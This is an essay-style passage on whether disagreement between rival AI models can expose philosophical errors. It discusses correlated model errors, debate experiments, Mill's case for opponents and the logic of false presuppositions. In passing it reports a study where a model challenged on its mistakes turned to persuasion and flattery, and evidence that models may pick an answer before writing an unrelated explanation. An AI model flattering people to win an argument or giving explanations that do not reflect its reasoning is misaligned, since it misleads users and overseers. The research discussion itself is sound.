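# Shared framings and unasked questions: what disagreement between AI models can and cannot reveal

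## What does it mean for disagreeing models to share a framing?

A framing is the way someone poses a problem: the question they ask, what it assumes, the options they consider and the words they use. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and answer questions, including philosophical ones, in ordinary prose. Two models can give incompatible answers to a question and still frame it in exactly the same way.

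Competition among AI developers is more likely to expose a philosophical mistake in an answer than one in the question itself. Some people expect competition to guard against lasting mistakes because if one company's model gets ethics wrong, a rival's model will contradict it and somebody will notice. But if the mistake is in the question, the rival's model may start from the same question and repeat the mistake.

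Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and anti-realists deny it. In 2026 a commenter on a web forum described a habit of finding philosophical views on which models disagree and pasting each model's replies to the other. In one exchange, GPT-5 defended moral realism, Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, and GPT-5 eventually got Opus to concede. This is one person's recollection of one conversation, and the comment leaves out the arguments, so we can't tell whether Opus conceded because GPT-5 argued well or because it persisted. A rerun might well go the other way. In a fuller version, a realist model and an anti-realist model might trade arguments for an hour while someone reads along.

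### The argument from competition

The case for trusting to that sort of exchange has four premises:

1. People come to rely on AI models for philosophical judgement.
2. Rival developers produce models that differ from one another.
3. The differences surface as disagreement that people can see.
4. Disagreement prompts scrutiny, and scrutiny corrects errors.

The conclusion is that philosophical errors will not become entrenched. An error is entrenched when it persists because the people who might correct it have come to rely on its source. The first premise therefore describes the danger, and the other three are meant to provide a remedy.

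Reliance on AI in general is easy to document. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a Reuters survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025, with information-seeking as the main use. The evidence for philosophy is mostly anecdotal. According to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that an AI had largely written, then decided to prohibit AI-authored content. The philosopher Butterfill told his department that AI would let many of them do much better research, and advised them to use only the most advanced models. But using a tool for research does not amount to deferring to it.

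AI models clearly differ in some respects, including their strengths and the policies that govern them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers can converge in performance while keeping distinct relative strengths. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, whereas Google lets developers adjust Gemini's filters for harassment or hate speech but always blocks certain core harms, as *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) notes. A values questionnaire comes closer to measuring philosophical views than strengths or filter settings do. The investor Tunguz reports that *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has been used to map moral beliefs in 100 countries since 1981. He was surprised at how far apart the models were, but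 most of them landed in the half of the map associated with individualism and self-expression.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 respondents marked the positions they accepted on a long list of standard philosophical questions. Early in 2026 an enthusiast on the same web forum gave the survey to several models, with five runs each at default settings. GPT-4o and Grok 3 favored immortality least, and GPT-4o rejected it in four of its five runs. The models also showed some variation on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. The strongest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took one box every time, and the models as a group leaned the same way less uniformly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey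 Results* reports that 31% of the philosophers chose one box and 39% chose two, while 73% of specialists in decision theory chose two.

Five runs per model is a small sample. Some of the figures also pool the models (83% of their answers favoured revising racial categories, against 32% of philosophers), so they can't show whether the models disagreed with each other or individual models changed their answers between runs. It is still fair to conclude that models differ on some philosophical questions. But in the two standard trolley cases, every model in every run would divert the runaway trolley to save more lives, and none would push a man into its path. The philosopher David Freeborn ran a similar test, reported in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, and found that models often agree where philosophers do not. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity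 in Silicon Philosophers*, report a similar loss of variety when models impersonate philosophers. So the third premise holds in part, because the models do visibly disagree, though less than their developers' rivalry might lead one to expect.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. One reason to believe it comes from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which two models debate before a human judge. They hope that honesty wins because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Ball and Hackemann give another reason, based on censorship. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and a user with access to a second model can immediately find out that something is missing. They argue, by analogy with journalism, that only a diversity of models can approach neutrality.

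Their evidence includes a counterexample. Western models also withhold material when people prompt them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so heavily influenced the text available in that language. Someone who asks both models the question in Chinese may therefore lose the contrast that revealed the omission.

The winner of an exchange can also be wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed, the more the model turned to persuasion, including flattery. A model that responds this way could win a concession from another model without having the better argument, which is another reason not to read much into Opus's defeat.

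### Where the scrutiny falls

Even if all four premises are true, scrutiny still goes to whatever is in dispute. When the realist model and the anti-realist model disagree about whether cruelty would be wrong in a world where everyone approved of it, the reader looks for the flaw in one of the two arguments. Nothing in the exchange leads the reader to question a claim that both models accept, since neither has given any reason to doubt it. The premises therefore support only the claim that competition puts pressure on errors about which models differ, which is narrower than the conclusion people draw from them.

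Pasting answers from one model into another may make matters worse. In United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that the pasted text carries its framing, assumptions, tone and confidence with it, so the second opinion only looks independent. He offers no measurements, and his claim that the receiving model "does not scrutinize what it receives" is too strong for an exchange in which one model persuaded the other to abandon its position. But his point about framing still holds, because a model can criticize a passage sentence by sentence and still accept its framing of the question.

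The same gap turns up, in a form that one can calculate, in the most careful statement of the hope that competition will make up for flawed models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a user, Alice, who must choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $y$. She consults $k$ models whose makers all want different things. Her utility $u_A(a,y)$ measures how good the outcome is for her, and $U_i(a,y)$ measures how good it is for maker $i$. The central condition is that some weighted mixture of the makers' utilities comes close to hers:

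$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and $c$ is any constant. Given this, and some further assumptions about what the models can convey or about how Alice picks among them, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. That holds in equilibrium, meaning when no maker can gain by changing its own model alone. No single model has to want what she wants.

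Their example is a doctor who consults models that different drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model favours good treatment and also tilts towards its sponsor's drug. If all the companies take part, the tilts cancel, and the simple average of the models' utilities is the doctor's own. Now add something that Collina and colleagues leave out, a tilt that every model shares, say towards drugs and away from rest. Write $s_i$ for the sponsor's tilt and $b$ for the shared one:

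$$U_i = u_A + s_i + b, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} U_i = u_A + b.$$

The average sheds every $s_i$ and keeps the whole of $b$, with five companies in the market or with five hundred. (The constant $c$ can't remove it, because $b$ favours some actions over others.)

For philosophy, two other features of the set-up seem to me at least as important to notice.

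Alice and every maker share the same list of actions and the same list of possible states, so no model can recommend an action that is missing from the list. The benchmark is Alice's utility as it stands, so if her values are mistaken, the best possible result in this game serves those mistaken values.

Their experiment on ethics follows the same pattern. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right) under a prompt that described an everyday person with common sense, and they treated those scores as the truth. A hundred reworded prompts stood in for imperfect rival models. The best weighted mixture of the hundred had about 52% less error than the best single one. In a second version, the prompts were based on six characters, including a utilitarian (who looks only at consequences), a deontologist (who looks to duties and rules), and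 a legal analyst. The mixture again beat any single character. Although these characters disagree about a great deal, they were all scoring actions that someone else had chosen and described.

### Errors without an answer key

In many fields, people can discover a mistake that models share even if nobody disputes it. If two models agree on faulty code, the program will still crash. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* contrasts philosophy with pictures of human hands, which image generators used to get wrong. Anyone can spot a bad hand, so developers got quick feedback and could train on more photographs until the problem went away. Philosophy has little high-quality material for a model to learn from, a lot of unhelpful material under the same label, and no check as simple as counting fingers.

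Philosophers do have arguments. They draw out what a theory implies, compare that with their judgements about particular cases, and revise one or the other, but they bring their own assumptions to this checking. The record is not very encouraging. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) claims that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and complains that theories keep coming back after supposedly being refuted. "Every" may be too strong, but the post's first example, moral realism, is a fair one. The models in the forum test leaned towards the view that there is little philosophical knowledge, while philosophers leaned towards the view that there is a lot.

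Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It argues that humans presumably know some philosophy, and that an AI can plausibly imitate whatever lets them know it. That may be right, but a good imitation of human philosophers would probably also inherit their habits of posing questions, and it would not come with a separate way to check the results. The difficulty grows if AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, as Carlsmith expects in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Disagreement between models is then one of the few signs that something has gone wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right, because they would also agree if they were all wrong in the same way.

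### Five things that disputing models may share

Go back to the realist model and the anti-realist model, an hour into their argument. They may have any of the following in common.

- The question, meaning what the parties are trying to answer. A student asks whether she may lie to a dying relative, and both models turn this into the question whether moral facts exist.
- Its presuppositions, the statements that must be true for the question to have any true direct answer. Both models argue over whether moral claims are objective or only express attitudes, and so both take for granted that all moral claims have the same standing, which would be false if claims about cruelty were objective and claims about modesty were not.
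- The list of options, which contains the live options, the answers that the parties treat as worth considering. Both models weigh moral facts that hold apart from all human thought against mere feeling, and neither mentions constructivism, the view that moral truths exist and depend on what reasonable people would agree to.
- The vocabulary, the words and distinctions in which the parties state their views. Both models use "objective" for whatever does not depend on opinion, and neither separates independence from one person's opinion from independence from everyone's.
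- The agenda, the choice of which questions come up at all. Both models spend the hour on whether moral facts exist, and neither asks how a person should act while unsure about it.

The framing of a problem consists of the question, its presuppositions, the options and the vocabulary. The agenda is the set of problems that get framed. It leaves out unasked questions, which bear on the matter but which no party raises. A careful reader of the transcript could find the ambiguity in "objective", but would not find the student's original worry if neither model repeated it.

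The person who sets the question often settles much of the framing before any model replies. In a small test, *Do language models have consistent moral views* turned ten dilemmas from philosophy into yes/no questions and put them to three models. The models could disagree about the answers, but they had no say in which dilemmas to discuss or whether "yes" and "no" covered the possibilities.

A direct answer accepts a question as posed and picks one of the answers it allows, while a corrective answer denies something the question takes for granted. A dispute that contains only direct answers does not change the framing. The PhilPapers Survey gave its human respondents some room to answer outside yes or no. On whether there is a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience), PhilPapers' *Survey Results* records 73% for yes, 18% for no and 9% for "Other". In the forum test, every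 run of every model produced a yes. The models may have accepted the question, or they may only have followed the prompt's format, and the answers would look the same either way.

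## Which errors does disagreement reveal?

Disagreement is good at revealing errors in the arguments that lead two sides to different answers, because each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument.

Disagreement can reveal an invalid step in an argument. Suppose a model argues that no moral code can be correct because societies accept different ones. A realist rival can point out that societies have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, so the conclusion doesn't follow even though the premise is true. Disagreement can also reveal a doubtful premise in a valid argument. Another model might argue that only experiences can make a life better or worse, so a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out. A rival that thinks the affair does harm her will reject the premise, and the reader will see that the conclusion depended on it.

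A rival can also produce a counterexample that the first model missed. One model might claim that to know something is to believe it truly and with good reason. The other could describe a woman who glances at a clock that shows two o'clock but stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most people would deny that she knows the time.

Disagreement sometimes reveals that a model has given one consideration more weight than another without justification. Suppose two models advise the student who wonders whether she may lie to her dying relative. Both mention honesty and kindness, but one concludes, without giving a reason, that honesty matters more. She might not notice the missing reason if she consulted only that model, but it is hard to miss once the other model puts kindness first. A rival answer probably helps most with this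 kind of error, because a patient reader can find an invalid step alone, whereas an argument with an arbitrary weighting looks sound.

Disagreement can reveal an error only if someone holds the contrary view, or at least argues for it. They also have to give reasons, because a bare "no" doesn't show where the error might be, and the reader has to be able to judge those reasons.

### Mill's case for opponents

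*On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, makes the classic argument for hearing the other side. Mill says that people are fallible but can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need discussion as well as experience because few facts are clear without explanation. He therefore argues that we are entitled to rely on an opinion only if its opponents have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and that anyone who silences them is claiming to be infallible.

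He gives four grounds for letting people dispute a received opinion:

1. The dissenting opinion may be true.
2. If it is false, it may still contain a part of the truth that the received opinion lacks.
3. If the received opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
4. In time they will lose hold of what it means.

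The first two grounds are about finding errors. The second is more surprising because it implies that a rival who is mostly wrong can still be valuable. Mill's example is Rousseau, who attacked civilization when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill thinks the admirers were closer to the truth overall, but Rousseau recognized the very truths they were missing. By the same reasoning, a model that is worse at philosophy than others may still be worth consulting.

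Mill thinks opposition matters most in morals, religion and politics. He says that in geometry all the argument is on one side, but elsewhere the truth depends on "a balance to be struck between two sets of conflicting reasons". An unjustified weighting of those reasons can lead to the wrong answer.

Mill requires that we hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and do their utmost for them, because a teacher's summary won't have the same force. Some evidence suggests this holds for models, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. Mill adds that where no opponents exist, we should imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. The arguments turn out to matter more than the role. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which a panel's votes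 were unanimous, and found that between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three standard question sets. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 verdicts. Showing it documents that contained counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and only 3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most of the wrong verdicts still survived.

Mill concedes that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and says the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". When models disagree, the bystander is the user, which is another reason to care more about what the user can learn from the exchange than about which model concedes.

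Mill argues mainly against suppressing opinion, and his argument doesn't imply that free discussion will catch every mistake. In the medieval university disputations he describes, students had to defend their own opinion and refute the opposing one. He considers this better training than anything in the schools of his own day. But the disputants took their premises from authority, which he calls an "incurable defect", so a mistake in a premise both students accepted could go unnoticed.

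### Five models that err together

Mill's first condition was that somebody holds the contrary view. With AI models this depends on whether they make their mistakes separately. Imagine five models that each answer 20% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others will make one, the chance that all five are wrong on the same question is

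$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or 0.032%. Now suppose that on 10% of questions a common source misleads all five, for instance a mistaken textbook that every one of them learned from. Each model still errs 20% of the time overall, so on the remaining questions it must err at a rate $q$ with $0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2$, which gives $q = 1/9$. If those remaining errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

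$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^5 \approx 0.10002.$$

That is about 10%, some 300 times as often as before, although no single model has got any worse.

With independent errors, when one model gets a question wrong, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four gets it right. With the common source, the chance drops to about 50%, because half of each model's errors are the shared ones. On yes/no questions, a unanimous answer from all five models is wrong about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent. With the common source, it is wrong about 17% of the time, so consulting all five is only slightly better than asking one. Adding more models with the same common source would hardly help, just as adding more drug companies could not cancel a bias they all shared.

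*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) builds a mathematical model of agreement between AI models from three quantities: the panel's average accuracy, the correlation between its members' errors, and the probability that a model that errs gives the same tempting wrong answer as the others. When errors are weakly correlated, the wrong answers scatter, so an answer that several models share is usually right. But shared misconceptions set a minimum error rate that reducing the correlation can't lower.

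### How often models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest measurement of correlated error. It reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

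Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This is a problem for the argument from competition, because people are most likely to rely on the most accurate models. Shared errors also weaken any check of one model by another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

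Random choice is a low baseline, though. People who write multiple-choice tests include wrong options that look right, so two students who both get a question wrong will often choose the same answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study of GPT and Claude models, mentions a question that all four models answered with D although the key said B. So the 60% doesn't prove that models share some peculiar blind spot. Whatever the cause, however, two models that make the same mistake will not reveal it by disagreeing.

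More recent results point the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, convert a correlation $\rho$ between three voters into the number of independent voters they are worth:

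$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

Putting 0.56 into this formula gives a rough estimate that the three frontier judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The panels that mixed frontier models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, did best.

Voting can also hide useful disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had given the correct answer on roughly nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong. Seeing the dissent would have warned a user that the majority might be wrong, but the user would still have needed a way to tell which dissenters were right.

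### Judges who agree with each other

Philosophy has no answer key, so results on tasks without one are especially relevant. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models independently rated each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

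| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Only task quality had requirements that a rater could verify, and on that scale the models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. On the other two scales, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. Averaging the ratings of more models didn't help, because the average moved towards a standard that the models shared but people did not.

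The people could be the ones who are wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same pattern more strongly in a small study of human rights cases, where three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did. Most philosophical judgements are closer to the first two rows of the table than to the third, so we should not be much reassured when every model on a panel finds an argument convincing.

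### Debate with a known answer

When models give opposite answers, researchers can test whether the dispute helps anyone find the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three short turns each. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, about half of whom began with a false general belief about it.

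Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, even among judges with strong prior beliefs.

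This is good evidence that a rival helps people, although guessing would have scored 50% and more than two in five judges still chose the false statement. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, helped further. Carro and colleagues found that these combined verdicts were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Letting the judges talk to each other did not improve accuracy further.

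Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, whose results were less consistent. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they often did as well answering on their own. In philosophy there is rarely a hidden text, so a debater has to help by pointing out a reason that the judge could have found but didn't.

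Model judges gained less than people did. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of model judges then discussed what they had read. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This gives some support to the hope that models from different companies correct one another, at least when the right answer is among those they are discussing.

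Copies of one model are a poor substitute for different models. Batra and colleagues had three copies of the same small model debate 2,400 questions, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. On questions with a known answer, debate beat a simple vote by at most about one percentage point. Debate also produced unanimous wrong answers more often than solitary reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When the copies disagreed at the start, the three of them were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies and found that debate used two to three times as much computation as solitary self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

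Giving the copies different roles may not change much. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) told three copies of one model to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert, and measured how similar their written reasoning was on 100 mathematics problems. By that measure the three amounted to about two distinct lines of reasoning. (Some of the similarity must come from the fact that all three were writing about the same problem.)

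Batra and colleagues also made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among models that went on to change their answer, between 48% and 65% already gave the new one at that point. These were small models, so the result may not carry over to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But it suggests that when one model concedes to another, it may choose its new answer before it writes an explanation, and the explanation may have little to do with the choice.

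### Agreement that one can see

Correlated answers at least produce agreement, which a reader can notice and distrust. If five models give the student the same advice, she can ask whether they all learned it from the same place, try a very different model, or look for a person who disagrees.

Models can disagree openly and still share a framing, and then she has no such prompt. Suppose one model tells her to lie to her relative, the other tells her to disclose everything, and both take these to be the only choices. She has opponents, reasons on each side and a dispute she can follow, which is all a rival needs to expose an error. Kim and colleagues' measure wouldn't flag the pair, because it counts how often models pick the same wrong option and these two have picked different ones. The debate experiments don't show how much she should trust the exchange either, because Carro and colleagues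 made sure that one of the two statements in every debate was true, and nobody has done that for her two options.

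## What happens when every rival answer rests on the same false assumption?

When every rival answer rests on the same false assumption, none of the answers is true, and a debate over them can make a reader more confident in the assumption. Suppose Jones lives in Portugal, and someone asks three models whether Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany. The models give three different answers, each with reasons.

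The question about Jones comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, which explains Belnap and Steel's 1976 logic of questions. In their terms, a direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether or not it is true. The question has three direct answers and presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three countries. "He doesn't live in any of them" is a corrective answer, because it denies the presupposition.

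### Why none of the answers can be true

Call the direct answers $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ and the presupposition $P$. By definition no answer can be true unless $P$ is, so each of them entails it:

$$A_i \models P \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Anything that follows from each of several statements also follows from the weaker claim that at least one of them is true:

$$A_1 \lor A_2 \lor \dots \lor A_n \models P.$$

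So if $P$ is false, no $A_i$ is true, however many answers there are. A fourth model that says "Italy" is as wrong as the others, and one that says "Portugal" is not answering the question as posed.

The same reasoning applies to a reader's confidence. Rival answers exclude one another, so their probabilities add up, and

$$\Pr(P) \ge \Pr(A_1) + \Pr(A_2) + \dots + \Pr(A_n).$$

Someone who finishes the exchange 50% confident in Italy, 30% in Spain and 20% in Germany must be certain that Jones lives in one of the three. If a good argument then moves her to 70%, 20% and 10%, the total is still 100%. Unless she left some probability for other possibilities at the start, weighing the three answers against each other will never make her doubt the assumption they share.

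Good criticism can even make things worse. Suppose one model correctly shows that Jones gave up his flat in Spain years ago, and another correctly shows that he has never had a German address. The reader rules out Spain and Germany and settles on Italy, more firmly than if she had consulted only one model. The dispute has exposed two errors, as its defenders hope, but it has also led her to a wrong answer, because Jones doesn't live in Italy either.

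Answering a question directly also seems to endorse its assumptions. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary knows better but says "65" anyway, Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. To extend the example, suppose Peter asks two models, and one says 65 and the other 58. He will notice that they disagree and may look for the king's date of birth, but both answers will seem to confirm independently that France has a king.

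An argument can assume one thing while its conclusion presupposes another. Plumer (2016), in *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, discusses an argument for the death penalty: serious crimes should receive the most severe punishment possible, so capital punishment should be the punishment for serious crimes. The conclusion follows only if capital punishment is the most severe punishment, and an opponent can reject that assumption by arguing that life in prison is worse. The conclusion also presupposes that there are serious crimes. An opponent who concludes that the punishment for serious crimes should be life in prison presupposes this too. This presupposition is harmless because it is true. But two people who argue about which punishment murderers deserve both presuppose that murderers deserve some punishment, and some philosophers deny that anyone does.

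### When one side must be right

The argument has an important limit, because some pairs of answers can't both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* calls two statements contradictories if they can't both be true and can't both be false, and contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. "Every moral claim is objective" and "No moral claim is objective" are contraries, and both are false if claims about cruelty are objective and claims about modesty are not. The contradictory of "Every moral claim is objective" is the weaker claim "Some moral claims are not objective".

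Aristotle's law of excluded middle prevents contradictories from both being false, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This means that in classical logic, a statement and its exact contradictory can't share a false presupposition. If $A$ and $\neg A$ both entailed $P$, then $A \lor \neg A$ would too. But $A \lor \neg A$ is true whatever the world is like, so $P$ would have to be as well. Therefore, when two models exactly contradict each other, one of them is right, even if they agree about everything else.

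When two models exactly contradict each other, one of them must be right, but disputants rarely limit themselves to exact contradiction. A model that also defends a position of its own makes a further claim, so both sides can be false. For example, an anti-realist model that says moral claims merely express attitudes is claiming much more than that not all moral claims are objective. Even in an exact contradiction, the model that is right can be right for a bad reason. One model might say that doctors may help a patient to die and another that they may not, while both rely on the same mistaken belief about what dying patients want.

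Speakers can also take something for granted that their words don't entail. Stalnaker (1973) proposed that presupposition depends on the beliefs, intentions and expectations of the people who use a sentence, as well as on its meaning. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, gives the example "Fred knows that the earth moves". Whether you accept or deny this, your listeners may fairly presume that you think the earth moves. Two models could disagree about whether Fred knows that the earth moves without either addressing whether it does.

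### The meeting that never took place

Both answers to a yes/no question can fail, even when it seems that one of them must be right. The encyclopedia's example is "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" If the meeting never took place, "yes" isn't true, and "no" also seems wrong. Philosophers explain this in two ways, usually with the example of a bald king of France.

Bertrand Russell took "The king of France is bald" to mean that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald. As *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* shows, the denial is then ambiguous. With $K$ for "is a king of France" and $B$ for "is bald", it can mean either of these:

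$$\exists x\,[Kx \land \forall y\,(Ky \leftrightarrow y = x) \land \neg Bx]$$

$$\neg \exists x\,[Kx \land \forall y\,(Ky \leftrightarrow y = x) \land Bx]$$

The upper formula is false, because it means that there is exactly one king of France and he is not bald. The lower one is true, because it means only that it is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald. The lower formula is the contradictory of Russell's original statement. But someone who says "The king of France isn't bald" while arguing about the king's hair usually means the upper formula, which is only a contrary of Russell's statement.

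P. F. Strawson disagreed with Russell. By Strawson's definition, quoted in Malinowski (2005), one statement presupposes another if the truth of the second is "a precondition of the truth-or-falsity" of the first. If France has no king, neither "The king of France is bald" nor its denial is true or false, so the law of excluded middle has nothing to apply to. The table compares the two accounts.

| Statement | France has a bald king | France has a king with hair | France has no king |
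|---|---|---|---|
| The king is bald | true | false | false (Russell), neither (Strawson) |
| The king is not bald | false | true | false (Russell), neither (Strawson) |
| There is no bald king | false | true | true |

When judging a dispute, it doesn't matter which account is correct, because on both, neither of the ordinary answers is true if there is no king.

Strawson's account has difficulty with sentences that have a false presupposition but strike people as simply false, such as "The king of France is in the kitchen". *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses von Fintel's explanation that such sentences also contain another untruth, which doesn't depend on the presupposition. Anyone can look in the kitchen and reject the sentence without learning that France has no king. Similarly, a model can refute its rival by finding an independent mistake, without correcting the false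 assumption they share.

### Ryle's improper question

Philosophers sometimes accuse whole traditions of sharing a false assumption. Gilbert Ryle attacked Descartes's view that a human being has a body, which is in space and obeys the laws of mechanics, and a mind, which is not and does not. Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, compares this view to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organized. Ryle called this a category mistake and thought Descartes had made one about minds.

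Materialists try to reduce the mind to physical processes, and idealists try to reduce the physical world to mental ones. Ryle says both are "answers to an improper question", because both accept that there are either minds or bodies and not both. Descartes could therefore be wrong without either of them being right. Ryle compares their assumption to saying that a woman bought either a left-hand and a right-hand glove or a pair of gloves, but not both. Two AI models could argue over which she bought even if both knew exactly what was on the receipt.

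In Ryle's account the two sides also share a vocabulary. Descartes took over the categories of mechanics, such as thing, process, cause and effect, and described the mind by negating whatever mechanics said about bodies: it was not in space and did not consist of motions. Minds became "bits of not-clockwork". *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* describes the long quarrel between Descartes's dualism and Hobbes's materialism as one in which each side correctly saw the main flaws in the other and then reproduced them in mirror image. If that is right, the disputants were good critics for centuries and their criticism still missed the assumption they shared. (Kant and Frank Ramsey used similar logic to explain why some disputes never end.)

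Ryle may be wrong, though. A materialist who says that the mind is nothing over and above the brain still accepts that minds exist, just as someone who says that a pair of gloves is nothing over and above the two gloves still accepts that there is a pair. She can reject the "not both" and remain a materialist. Ryle's charge works better against someone who denies outright that there are minds, or that there are bodies. So philosophers can dispute whether materialists and idealists share a false presupposition, whereas the question of whether a meeting took place can usually be settled by checking the minutes.

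### How often models correct a false question

One could avoid the trap by treating "neither" as an answer like any other. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's 1984 theory of questions, the possible answers to a question cover every possible situation, so "Is Ann coming, or Bill?" has a true answer even if both stay at home. The encyclopedia counts this as a weakness, because "neither" plainly has a different status from "Ann". But treating "neither" as an ordinary answer would be a good policy for a user who consults several models. If even one model says that France has no king, the reader can see that the king's existence is in doubt. Whether competition between models helps therefore depends on how readily they give corrective answers.

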